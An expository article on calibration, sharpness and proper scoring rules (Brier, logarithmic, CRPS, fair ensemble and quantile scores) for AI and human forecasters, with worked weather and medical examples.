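# Calibration and proper scoring rules for AI systems that make high-stakes forecasts

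## What does it mean for an AI system to give a probability?

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome of something not yet observable. Weather services have issued such forecasts for decades. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists flood risk, renewable energy, finance, epidemiology and preventive medicine among the fields that now use them routinely. A growing share of these forecasts comes from AI systems, programs that learn from past data how to turn current information into a forecast. A learned weather model predicts the weather using patterns in decades of past weather, whereas a traditional model solves the equations of physics. A clinical risk model uses a patient's record to estimate the probability of an event such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within a set period. A language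 model, a program that generates text, can give a percentage when asked about a future event, such as whether two countries will sign a treaty by June.

The theory for judging these probabilities is much older than the AI systems that now produce them. Most of it came from meteorology. It applies to both people and programs, so "forecaster" can mean either.

### Why a forecast should be a distribution

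Suppose a roofer has to decide whether to cover an open roof overnight. The cover costs $200, and a soaked ceiling would cost $2,000. A forecast of "no rain" is of little use, because it could mean a 2% chance of rain or a 40% chance. If the forecast is a 30% chance of rain, leaving the roof open has an expected cost of $600 (30% of $2,000), so the roofer should pay for the cover. At 5%, the expected cost is only $100, so the cover isn't worth buying. The break-even point is 10%. A neighbour planning a barbecue will have a different break-even point but can use the same forecast.

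A single-value forecast of a quantity also leaves out how likely other values are. A gardener who hears that tonight's low will be 36°F still does not know whether to bring the seedlings in. If the forecast is a bell-shaped curve centred on 36°F with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2°F, the chance of 32°F or below is about 2%. With the same centre and a standard deviation of 6°F, it is about 25%.

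A forecaster's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible outcomes. For rain, it is two numbers, such as 30% for rain and 70% for no rain. For temperature, it is a curve that a gardener can use to find the probability of frost and a power company can use to find the probability of a cold night.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy, quoted in Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, held that ignoring uncertainty generally causes the "largest possible reduction in quality and value". That is too strong for a user who would do the same thing at 5% as at 60%, but it fits the roofer well enough. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, reviewed 25 years of research and reports in its release *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* that, contrary to a common worry among forecasters, the public can understand probability forecasts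 and may find them more useful.

### Where the numbers come from

A single run of a weather model produces one forecast. To get a distribution, forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions, typically 20 to 50 times according to the Met Office, and treat the results as a sample of what could happen. If 15 of 50 runs show rain in Denver, the raw probability of rain is 30%. This set of results is called an ensemble. The term can also mean a set of different models used together, such as the blend of learned and physics-based models that the US National Hurricane Center uses for its official forecasts.

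*Enter the ensembles* (2024), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes another way for learned weather models to produce an ensemble. ECMWF trained a neural network to remove random noise from a future state of the atmosphere, given the present state. To make a forecast, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps until a weather state twelve hours ahead remains, then repeats the process for the next twelve hours. Different starting noise produces a different forecast, and ECMWF's first version produced 51 of them.

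Each run takes little computing. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that, according to the US weather agency NOAA, its learned model needs 0.3% of the computing its physics-based model uses for a 16-day forecast. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model can generate 1,000 scenarios for every tropical cyclone. More runs give a finer count, but they do not correct an error that all the runs share. If all 1,000 scenarios contain the same mistake about the winds that steer the storm, 900 of them may show it hitting the same wrong stretch of coast.

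Clinical risk models usually compute a probability from a formula, while a language model may write "30%" at the end of a paragraph. Neither method guarantees that events given a 30% probability will happen 30% of the time.

### Calibration

Whether or not it rains, a single day cannot show that a 30% forecast of rain was right or wrong. That takes a long run of forecasts. Under the usual definition, given by Dawid (1982) in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events to which it assigns 30% happen, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Forecasts of a quantity can be tested using intervals. Weather forecasters experimented with statements such as a 75% probability that Denver's maximum temperature would lie between 63°F and 67°F. Over many days, 75% of such intervals should contain the actual maximum. The share of outcomes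 that fall inside the stated intervals is their coverage.

This definition doesn't require a "true" probability of rain on a given day. Defining one would mean picking out a set of days identical in all relevant respects, and Dawid doubted that this was practically meaningful or that two forecasters would pick the same days. In *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), he later argued for judging forecasters only by their forecasts and the outcomes, regardless of method. This is useful for learned models, whose workings are hard to follow. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher quoted in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), is uneasy about not knowing why DeepMind's model gets the right answer, but one can still check its probabilities. Likewise, whether or not anything like a belief lies behind a language model's "30%", one can collect all the events to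 which it gave 30% and count how many happened.

A single successful forecast is poor evidence of calibration. When Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida, in October 2026, DeepMind's model had predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models had at first predicted southeastern Louisiana. That was an impressive forecast of one storm's path, but it takes many storms to find out whether storms reach the places to which the model gives a 30% chance about 30% of the time.

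### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster can easily be calibrated by always stating the long-run frequency of an event. This is called a base-rate forecast, or climatology in meteorology. If it rains on 30% of days in some town, a forecaster who announces 30% every day is calibrated, as Dawid pointed out, but the roofer learns no more from the forecast than from an almanac. For a quantity, the base-rate forecast is the whole historical distribution. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of Seattle's maximum temperature on 4 July, for which the forecast would be a smoothed version of the local historical record for that date. The paper notes that such forecasts are "calibrated by construction, but often lack sharpness".

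Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, so we can measure it before any outcome is known, whereas calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes. A blog post, *gneiting on calibration and sharpness* (2019), compares calibration to an estimator's lack of bias and sharpness to its precision.

Tilmann Gneiting, Fadoua Balabdaoui and Adrian Raftery proposed that forecasters should maximise the sharpness of their predictive distributions, subject to calibration, and most of the field has since adopted this aim. Calibration comes first because a forecaster that only ever says 0% or 100% is as sharp as possible, but worthless if events don't match its forecasts. Among calibrated forecasters, the sharper one is better.

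A simulation in Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, shows how much calibration alone can miss. On each of 10,000 simulated occasions, the computer draws a number μ from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1. Here μ represents everything that the present state of the atmosphere reveals about tomorrow. An ideal forecaster sees μ and gives the second curve as the forecast. A base-rate forecaster ignores μ and always gives the long-run distribution of outcomes, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2. Half of that variance comes from the day-to-day variation in μ, and the other half from uncertainty that no forecaster could remove.

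Both forecasters issue intervals that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. The ideal forecaster's intervals contained it 90.0% of the time and the base-rate forecaster's 90.7%, so their coverage was about equally good. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, at 3.29 units wide compared with 4.65. The ideal forecaster also had a better average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a penalty that reflects both calibration and sharpness, so lower is better. Its average was 0.56, compared with 0.78 for the base-rate forecaster.

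Ten real rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) show the same thing on a small scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions. The average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, is about 0.095. (Brier's own figures are twice as large because he added the errors for "rain" and "no rain".) Saying 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.21, even with the frequency known in advance. Ten forecasts are far too few to prove skill, but the example shows that skill consists of telling wet days from dry ones.

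How sharp a forecaster can be depends on what can be known. For a fair coin, 50% is the best anyone can do. *Probabilistic forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) therefore adds the words "on the basis of the available information set" to the aim of maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured, in deliberately loose terms, that pursuing sharpness subject to calibration amounts to pursuing the ideal forecast. Whether this holds depends on how calibration is defined, and it fails under weak definitions. Gneiting and colleagues constructed forecasters that pass a weak test but are sharper than the ideal forecaster, which means that these forecasters claim more certainty than the situation allows.

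### When the cases change

Calibration depends on the events as well as the forecasts, so a forecaster can lose it without changing how it forecasts. In the town where it rains on 30% of days, a daily forecast of 30% is calibrated because it matches the town's record. If the climate dries until it rains on only 20% of days, the same forecast becomes ten percentage points too high.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train or test a model and the cases it is later used on. A hospital may buy a risk model built on another hospital's patients, among whom the disease was rarer. Users may ask a language model about a kind of crisis that its training data barely covers. Hurricane models learn from past storms, but climate change is making hurricanes stronger and slower, as The Straits Times notes. Good calibration on a test is therefore evidence about cases like those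 in the test, although a shift doesn't prove that a given model will fail.

### What makes a forecast high-stakes

A forecast is high-stakes when a decision with serious consequences depends on it and its errors may be rare, delayed or hard to see. For example, an unnecessary evacuation is expensive, but failing to order one before a storm hits is far worse. By contrast, a roofer who plans work around a daily weather forecast sees the outcome the next morning and can compare many forecasts with the weather over a season.

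Rare events are the hardest to learn from. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent disasters when the true chance of each is 3%. The forecaster expects one disaster, but the true average is three. About one time in five, there will be one disaster or none, and the record will look fine even though the risk is three times what the forecaster stated. With long-range questions about war or politics, the answer may come years after the decision. In medicine, a doctor may send a patient home because of a low risk score, and if the patient then falls ill and goes to a different hospital, the people who rely on the score never learn of the error.

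### A short history

Much of this work began with the wish to grade weather forecasters fairly. In 1950 Brier, at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the squared-error score that now bears his name. He wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters into "playing the system" by stating something other than what they thought would happen. In 1952 I. J. Good put forward the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster expects the lowest loss by reporting what it believes. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of that property to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. In 1971 Leonard Savage used proper scoring rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent,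 meaning that they obey the laws of probability, must expect to be well calibrated, although real forecasters rarely are. His 1984 paper made the comparison of forecasts with outcomes into a general approach to statistics. Two papers from 2007 gave the subject its present form. Gneiting and colleagues set out the aim of sharpness subject to calibration, along with tools for checking both. Gneiting and Raftery, in the journal version of their 2005 report, characterised proper scoring rules for outcomes of any kind. They wrote scores as rewards to be maximised, but most later work writes them as losses to be minimised.

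## Why does a proper scoring rule reward honest probabilities?

Suppose a company wants to know what a forecaster believes, and charges the forecaster a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome. As Gneiting pointed out in a talk, a forecaster who wants a low penalty will report honestly only if the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. Proper scoring rules are the penalties that meet this condition.

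### The definition

Let S(P, y) be the loss when the forecast is P and the outcome is y. Suppose the forecaster believes that the outcome follows the distribution Q. The expected loss from reporting P, written S(P, Q), is the average of S(P, y) over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under Q. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

so that no report has a lower expected loss than the belief itself. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q, so that every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery think that Winkler and Murphy coined the term in 1968.

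The definition also works without beliefs. Q can stand for the actual frequencies of the outcomes, and a forecast that matches them has the lowest expected loss. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, grants that philosophers may object to a "true" distribution, but argues that imagining an oracle whose uncertainty is right given the available observations is enough. This reading suits computer programs, which developers adjust until the average loss is low. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* (2007) argues that only proper scores evaluate forecasts consistently, whether or not anyone is trying to influence a forecaster.

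### The Brier and logarithmic scores

For a yes-or-no event, let q be the probability that the forecaster believes and p the probability that it reports. The Brier score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The forecaster expects the first loss with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

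Only (p − q)² depends on the report. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The other term, q(1 − q), is the loss that even an honest forecaster must expect.

The logarithmic score is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, so the expected loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected loss falls until p reaches q and then rises.

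With more than two outcomes, a short proof uses the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1. If the forecaster believes q₁, q₂, … and reports p₁, p₂, …, the extra expected loss compared with reporting honestly is the sum of qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ). The negative of this is the sum of qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is at most the sum of qᵢ(pᵢ/qᵢ − 1). That sum is the total of the p's minus the total of the q's, or 1 − 1 = 0. The extra loss is therefore never negative, and is zero only when every pᵢ equals qᵢ.

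### Why absolute error fails

Unlike either score, absolute error, |p − y|, rewards exaggerated forecasts. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, the expected error is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p. This is a straight line in p, so the forecaster does best to report 0% if q is below 50% and 100% if q is above 50%.

The table shows the expected losses of a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 30%.

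| Reported chance of rain | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

If scored by absolute error, this forecaster would report a 0% chance of rain. The roofer would then leave the roof open, saving the $200 cost of the cover but facing an expected cost of $600.

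Lindgren shows that absolute error is the right loss for eliciting the median of a quantity, the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, and rain has a 30% chance, the median is 0. Reporting 0 therefore gives the correct median, but not the probability of rain.

A common way to grade classifiers is to count wrong yes-or-no calls. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report gets the best expected score but some dishonest reports match it. If a classifier's belief is 70%, its expected error rate is 30% whether it reports 51%, 70% or 99%.

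### One picture for all proper rules

Gneiting and Raftery's characterisation theorem shows that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function, whose graph curves upwards like a bowl, and the tangents to that graph. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards. If scores are losses instead, the graph curves downwards.

For a yes-or-no event, the picture is a dome-shaped curve above a horizontal axis of probabilities from 0 to 1. For the Brier score, the curve is H(p) = p(1 − p), which is zero at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. The tangent line at p = 0.3 gives the losses for a report of 30%. Its height at p = 1 is the loss if the event happens, and its height at p = 0 is the loss if it doesn't. The curve has height 0.21 and slope 0.4 at p = 0.3, so the tangent line's height is 0.49 at p = 1 and 0.09 at p = 0. These are the Brier losses, 0.7²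 and 0.3².

The proof that any such dome gives a proper rule takes three steps:

1. A forecaster with belief q gives weight q to the right-hand edge and 1 − q to the left-hand edge. The weighted average of the heights at the two ends of a straight line is the line's height in between, so the expected loss of any report is the height of its line above q.
2. A tangent to a dome never passes below the dome. Above q, no line can therefore be lower than the dome itself.
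3. The line that touches the dome above q is exactly that low, and it belongs to the honest report.

We can also start with a proper rule and recover its dome. Each possible report has a straight line that runs from the loss if the event doesn't happen, on the left, to the loss if it does, on the right. The lowest line above each belief traces the lower edge of all these lines. That edge can only bend downwards, so it forms a dome, perhaps with corners or straight sides. Because the rule is proper, the lowest line above q is the line for report q. That line meets the dome above q and lies on or above it everywhere else, so it is a tangent.

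Each possible report has an expected loss that plots as a straight line against the forecaster's belief. Under a proper rule, these lines lie on or above a dome, and each touches it where the belief equals the report. The rule is strictly proper only if the dome curves everywhere. If part of the dome is straight, a single line touches that whole part, and the forecaster has no reason to prefer one report there to another. Counting wrong calls gives a tent-shaped dome with its peak at 50%, so reports of 51% and 99% do equally well. Absolute error has no such dome, because all its lines pass through the same point, a loss of 0.5 at a belief of 50%. The lowest line is the one for a report of 0% when the belief is below 50%, and the one for 100% when it is above, so the forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting one of these extremes.

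The same argument works for three outcomes, with flat planes in place of lines, and for whole predictive distributions. In the loss form that Waghmare and Ziegel use, every proper rule can be written as

S(P, y) = H(P) + h(y) − (the average of h under P),

where H is the dome and h describes its slope at P. The technical condition is that an honest forecaster's expected loss must be finite, although a dishonest report may have an infinite one. The theorem is also a recipe. As scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* points out, users can construct new scoring rules that reflect their own preferences.

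### Entropy and excess loss

The height of the dome above q is the expected loss of an honest forecaster with belief q. Statisticians call this loss the entropy of the rule, and it measures the uncertainty in the belief. For the Brier score it is q(1 − q). For the logarithmic score it is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), the Shannon entropy. Both are highest when q is 50% and zero when q is 0% or 100%.

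The gap above q between the dome and the line for report p is the extra loss from reporting p. This is the rule's divergence, so

expected loss = entropy + divergence.

The Brier score's divergence is the squared distance (p − q)². The logarithmic score's divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) from the proof above.

These two divergences penalise errors differently. For a forecaster who believes 30%, the Brier score adds 0.04 to the expected loss for a report of either 10% or 50%. The logarithmic score adds 0.15 for a report of 10% but only 0.08 for one of 50%. It is also far more sensitive to errors near 0% and 100% than near 50%, because its entropy curve bends most sharply at the extremes. Reporting 2% instead of 1% adds about 16 times as much expected loss as reporting 51% instead of 50%, whereas the Brier score penalises the two errors equally.

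No proper scoring rule has an extra loss of |p − q|. Savage proved that if the extra loss for a yes-or-no event stays the same when p and q are swapped, it must be a multiple of (p − q)².

The dome also explains why proper rules reward knowledge. Suppose the town where it rains on 30% of days has two equally common kinds of day, one with a 10% chance of rain and one with a 50% chance. The base-rate forecaster says 30% every day and has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds apart has an expected score of 0.09 on the drier days and 0.25 on the wetter ones, which averages 0.17. The average height of two points on a dome is never more than the dome's height midway between them, so extra information cannot raise the expected loss of an honest forecaster who uses it correctly.

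### The Pacific Northwest study

An improper score can do harm even when nobody tries to game it. Gneiting and Raftery showed this in their 2005 report with forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest from a five-member ensemble at the University of Washington. All five members used the same weather model, but each started from a different weather centre's estimate of the state of the atmosphere. They used 16,015 records from the first half of 2000, each containing five forecasts made 48 hours ahead and the pressure later observed.

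The ensemble's spread was too small. The average of the five forecasts had a typical error of 3.30 millibars (mb), but the typical spread among them was only 2.13 mb. Gneiting and Raftery therefore replaced the five values with a bell curve centred on their average. They set its standard deviation to the ensemble's multiplied by a factor r, so an r above 1 widens the forecast. Because the typical error was 1.55 times the typical spread, r probably needed to be roughly 1.55. They tried factors up to 5 and recorded which one gave the best average under each of six scores.

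Four of the scores were proper, and all four were best with a wider forecast. The best factor was 1.62 under the CRPS (the Brier score summed over every threshold of a quantity), 1.84 under the spherical score, 2.18 under the quadratic score (the Brier score's counterpart for densities), and 2.41 under the logarithmic score. The other two scores were improper. The linear score, which is the density the forecast gave to the observed pressure, had a best factor of 0.05. The probability score, which is the probability the forecast gave to values within 1 mb of the observed pressure, had a best factor of 0.02. With the ensemble's typical spread, a factor of 0.05 means a stated standard deviation of about 0.1 mb, although the forecasts were typically wrong by more than 3 mb.

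Coverage provides a separate check. Intervals meant to contain half of the observations did so at a factor of 1.78, and those meant to contain 90% did so at 2.11. Both values fall within the range of best factors under the proper scores. The logarithmic score gave the highest factor because it penalises a confident miss very heavily and the five forecasts sometimes nearly coincided.

The two improper scores sound reasonable because they reward a forecast for the probability it gave to what happened. For a yes-or-no event, maximising this probability is equivalent to minimising absolute error, since |p − y| is 1 minus the probability given to what happened. The linear score also rewards overconfidence when the forecast is a bell curve. If a forecast's errors have standard deviation σ and the forecast states a standard deviation of s, the average linear score is 1/√(2π(σ² + s²)), which is highest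 when s is zero, however large the errors are. Taking the logarithm of the density makes the score proper. According to *Scoring probabilistic forecasts*, the logarithmic score is in effect the only proper score for a continuous quantity that depends only on the density at the outcome.

Lindgren gives another example of an appealing formula that fails. It adds the stated variance to the squared error of the forecast's mean, to penalise both vagueness and inaccuracy. The expected loss is the true variance, plus the squared difference between the forecast's mean and the true mean, plus the stated variance. A forecaster can reduce the last term to zero by claiming to be certain.

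Not everyone has accepted that propriety is essential. In *Another look at Proper Scoring Rules*, Wilson and Gneiting (2007) raise the view that convenience and users' understanding also count, and that "nearly proper" scores might be good enough. This view is defensible for a summary that nobody tries to optimise. It is much weaker when a computer searches for the settings with the best score, because the search will choose whatever settings the score favours, as it did in the Pacific Northwest.

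### Skill scores

The split into entropy and divergence creates a practical problem. A forecaster in a desert will have a lower average Brier score than an equally good forecaster in a town with changeable weather, because dry days in a desert are easy to predict. To allow for this, meteorologists use skill scores, which compare a forecaster with a reference, usually the base-rate forecast. For a loss such as the Brier score, where a perfect forecast scores zero,

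skill = 1 − (forecaster's average loss ÷ reference's average loss).

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1 and the reference has a skill of 0. A negative skill means the forecaster did worse than the reference.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, because the reference's loss also depends on the outcome. On a single day in the town where the base rate is 30%, the reference's Brier score will be 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it doesn't. The skill score divides the forecaster's Brier score by the reference's, so an error on a dry day counts more than five times as much as an equal error on a wet day. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% therefore does best by reporting about 16%, which has an expected skill of 0.14, compared with −0.64 for the honest 50%.

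The distortion shrinks as the number of forecasts grows, because the reference's average loss becomes nearly constant, and dividing by a constant fixed in advance causes no distortion. Murphy proved in 1973 that, for the Brier skill score, the benefit of hedging becomes negligible with enough independent forecasts. But averaging many skill scores, each based on a few forecasts, does not remove the distortion. Rare events make this worse. If an event has a 1% chance on each of 100 independent occasions, more than a third of such batches will contain no event, and the reference will score almost perfectly in them. Comparing forecasters by their average losses on the same events is safer, because the average of a proper score is still proper.

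In medical survival studies, some patients leave before the event of interest has happened, so researchers know only that it had not happened by then. Waghmare and Ziegel report that several scores devised for such data, including adaptations of the CRPS and the Brier score, were later found to be improper.

### The limits of the guarantee

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities on average, but a dishonest forecast can still score better on a single day. Suppose two forecasters both believe that the chance of rain is 30%, but one of them reports 10%. On a dry day, which both consider 70% likely, the dishonest forecaster gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.01 against 0.09. The honest forecaster still does better in the long run because the dishonest one scores so much worse on wet days, 0.81 against 0.49. In a one-day contest that pays only the winner, however, reporting 10%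 is the better strategy. Honesty minimizes a forecaster's expected loss, while a prize for first place rewards maximizing the chance of winning.

The guarantee also depends on the kind of outcome. The logarithmic score is strictly proper for densities when the outcome can be any number. But if a thermometer records only whole degrees, a forecaster can put a tall, narrow spike of density on each whole number and make its loss arbitrarily low. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in 2005 at a forecasting challenge in Southampton. It disappears if the forecaster has to give probabilities for the values that can actually occur. The proofs also assume that the belief q doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports, which fails if the forecast itself changes the outcome.

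In high-stakes forecasting, proper scoring rules are particularly weak at penalizing errors in the tails of a distribution, where the extreme outcomes lie. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a result by Brehmer and Strokorb that, under weak conditions, for any given distribution there is another whose extremes behave differently but whose extra expected loss is arbitrarily small. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about the worst floods and still get almost the same average score.

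Finally, an honest forecaster can be wrong. Suppose a forecaster sincerely believes that the chance of rain is 60% on days when it is really 30%. Given that belief, saying 60% gives it the best expected Brier score, 0.24. But it will actually average 0.30, which is worse than the 0.21 it would have averaged by always saying 30%.

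## How is a forecast of a quantity scored?

Suppose a forecaster gives tomorrow's maximum temperature as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the actual maximum is 23°C. The Brier score applies to yes-or-no events, but this forecast spreads probability across all temperatures. Several proper scores can rate such a forecast against its outcome with a single number. They differ in what the forecaster must report and in how they score a near miss.

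### The logarithmic score

For a numerical quantity, the logarithmic score is −ln f(y), where y is the outcome and f(y) is the forecast's density, the height of its curve at that point. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals

ln σ + ½ ln(2π) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The first term penalises a wide forecast, and the last penalises a miss relative to the stated spread. In the example, these terms are 0.69 and 1.13, and the constant between them is 0.92, so the total is 2.74. Because the formula squares the miss, an outcome of 26°C would make the last term four times as large.

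A log score, the negative natural log of the density forecast at the outcome, is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the unit of measurement. For temperature, density is probability per degree, so switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides every density by 1.8 and adds 0.59 to every score. The differences between forecasters' scores stay the same.

Only the density at the outcome counts, so a forecaster gets no more credit for putting probability at 22.5°C than at 5°C. According to Gneiting and Raftery, the statistician José Bernardo argued that only the probability close to the true value should matter, while atmospheric scientists wanted a score that gives credit for near misses.

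The logarithmic score is hard to apply to many forecasts because they have no density. A rainfall forecast gives some probability to exactly zero, and an ensemble is only a list of values. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) point out in *Verification* that one has to fit a curve to an ensemble before taking its logarithmic score. The result depends partly on how well the curve fits.

### The CRPS

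The continuous ranked probability score avoids densities by using the probability of staying at or below each threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be x or lower, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. The squared difference is the Brier score for the threshold x. In the example, the forecast gave a 69% chance of 21°C or lower. That didn't happen, so the Brier score at 21°C is 0.48. The forecast gave a 99.4% chance of 25°C or lower, which did happen, so the Brier score there is almost zero. Each Brier score is multiplied by a small range of temperature, so adding up the results across all thresholds gives a CRPS in degrees, here 1.99°C.

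A point forecast of 20°C amounts to certainty that the temperature will be exactly 20°C. If the temperature turns out to be 23°C, the forecast is completely wrong at every threshold between 20°C and 23°C and right everywhere else, so its CRPS is 3°C, the same as its absolute error. CRPS therefore puts probabilistic forecasts and point forecasts on the same scale.

For a normal forecast there is an exact formula. With z = (y − μ)/σ,

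CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ is the density of the standard normal curve and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. In the example z is 1.5. The table shows what happens if the forecaster keeps the mean at 20°C but states a different spread. The last column gives the long-run average CRPS if the mean is right and outcomes really vary around it with a standard deviation of 2°C.

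| Stated standard deviation | CRPS, outcome 23°C | Logarithmic score, outcome 23°C | Long-run average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C (point forecast) | 3.00 | infinite | 1.60 |
| 1°C | 2.44 | 5.42 | 1.22 |
| 2°C | 1.99 | 2.74 | 1.13 |
| 4°C | 1.79 | 2.59 | 1.31 |
| 8°C | 2.31 | 3.07 | 2.07 |

On this day, a standard deviation of 4°C would have scored better than the honest 2°C because 23°C was a fairly large miss. But the honest forecast has the best average score in the long run.

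Once the outcome is far outside the forecast, each further degree adds only about one degree to the CRPS. Had the temperature reached 35°C, the CRPS would have been 13.9°C, which is only slightly better than the point forecast's 15°C but still finite. This slow growth makes the CRPS robust to a few bad forecasts, but the penalty can be too small where a single confident miss would be a disaster. Some versions give extra weight to extreme thresholds.

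### Scoring an ensemble

The CRPS has a second form that gives the same number:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast, and E means the average over all such draws. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome, and the second is half the average distance between two draws. In the example, the two terms are 3.12°C and 1.13°C.

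The first term alone would be improper. A forecaster could minimise it by putting all the probability on the median, just as absolute error favours reports of 0% or 100% for rain. The second term lowers the loss for forecasts with more spread, and the ½ makes that reduction the right size. Without the ½, a forecaster reporting a normal distribution could always lower its expected loss by claiming a wider spread.

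This form suits ensembles because it needs only a list of values. For M members x₁, …, x_M, the CRPS is the average distance from the members to the outcome, minus half the average distance between members. Suppose three runs of a weather model give 18°C, 20°C and 22°C, and the outcome is again 23°C. The distances to the outcome are 5, 3 and 1, which average 3. The distances between members average 1.78 over all nine ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. The CRPS is therefore 3 − 1.78/2 = 2.11°C. Developers can calculate it for any model that produces samples, and some use it to train learned weather models.

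### Why small ensembles need a correction

The calculation above treats the three values as the entire forecast, each with a probability of one third. But the members are usually a sample from a wider distribution, and the aim is to judge that distribution. The plain formula is then biased, because three of the nine pairs match a member with itself and have a distance of zero, so the average distance understates the distribution's spread.

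With M ensemble members, the plain formula gives only (M − 1)/M of the credit for spread that the underlying distribution should get. A wide distribution loses more credit than a narrow one, so the plain score favours overconfidence. Ferro (2014) calculated the size of this effect for normal distributions in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*. If the true standard deviation is 1, the best expected score comes from drawing the ensemble from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.38 for two members, 0.63 for four and 0.79 for eight. The same calculation gives 0.96 for 50 members.

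The fair CRPS leaves out the self-pairs, so it divides the sum of the distances by M(M − 1) instead of M². In the example, the six remaining pairs have an average distance of 2.67, and the score falls from 2.11°C to 3 − 1.33 = 1.67°C. The expected fair score is the CRPS of the underlying distribution, whatever the size of the ensemble, so it is useful for comparing ensembles of different sizes. Under the plain formula, the average score of a calibrated ensemble of M members is 1 + 1/M times that of its underlying distribution, which is 10% worse for ten members and 0.1% worse for 1,000.

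The correction may make little difference to a comparison of two similar systems. Ferro applied it to seasonal rainfall forecasts from ECMWF and Météo-France. ECMWF's score fell from 51 to 49 millimetres a month and Météo-France's fell from 42 to 39, so Météo-France stayed ahead. The correction matters more when a computer tunes a small ensemble to get the best score.

The correction does not work for a single run, which has no other member to be compared with. Ferro shows that no fair score for one member can distinguish a good distribution from a bad one that allows the same outcomes. The correction also does not make forecasters draw their members at random. Two members at −1,000°C and 1,000°C have a fair CRPS of zero for any temperature between them, so a forecaster who chose the values by hand could get a perfect score. The usual formula also assumes that members are independent. If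 they are not, the right correction depends on how they are correlated, which forecasters rarely report.

The plain version of the score is sometimes the right one. *Ensemble forecasts*, in the scoringrules software documentation, points out that people who make decisions from an ensemble generally have only its members to go on. If a flood manager treats the proportions in eight runs as probabilities, the small size of the ensemble is a real defect, and the score should reflect it.

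### Quantiles and intervals

Some forecasters state only a few quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding. The quantile loss, or pinball loss, for a stated quantile q at level τ is

- 2τ(y − q) if the outcome is above q, and
- 2(1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below.

The quantile loss has the same units as the quantity. At the 90% level, a forecast that is a degree too low has nine times the loss of one that is a degree too high. Raising the forecast q slightly lowers the loss in proportion to τ for each outcome above q and raises it in proportion to 1 − τ for each outcome below. These effects balance when a share τ of outcomes lies below q, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the quantile they believe. In the temperature example, the 90% quantile is 22.56°C and the outcome is 0.44°C higher, so the loss is 2 × 0.9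 × 0.44 = 0.79°C.

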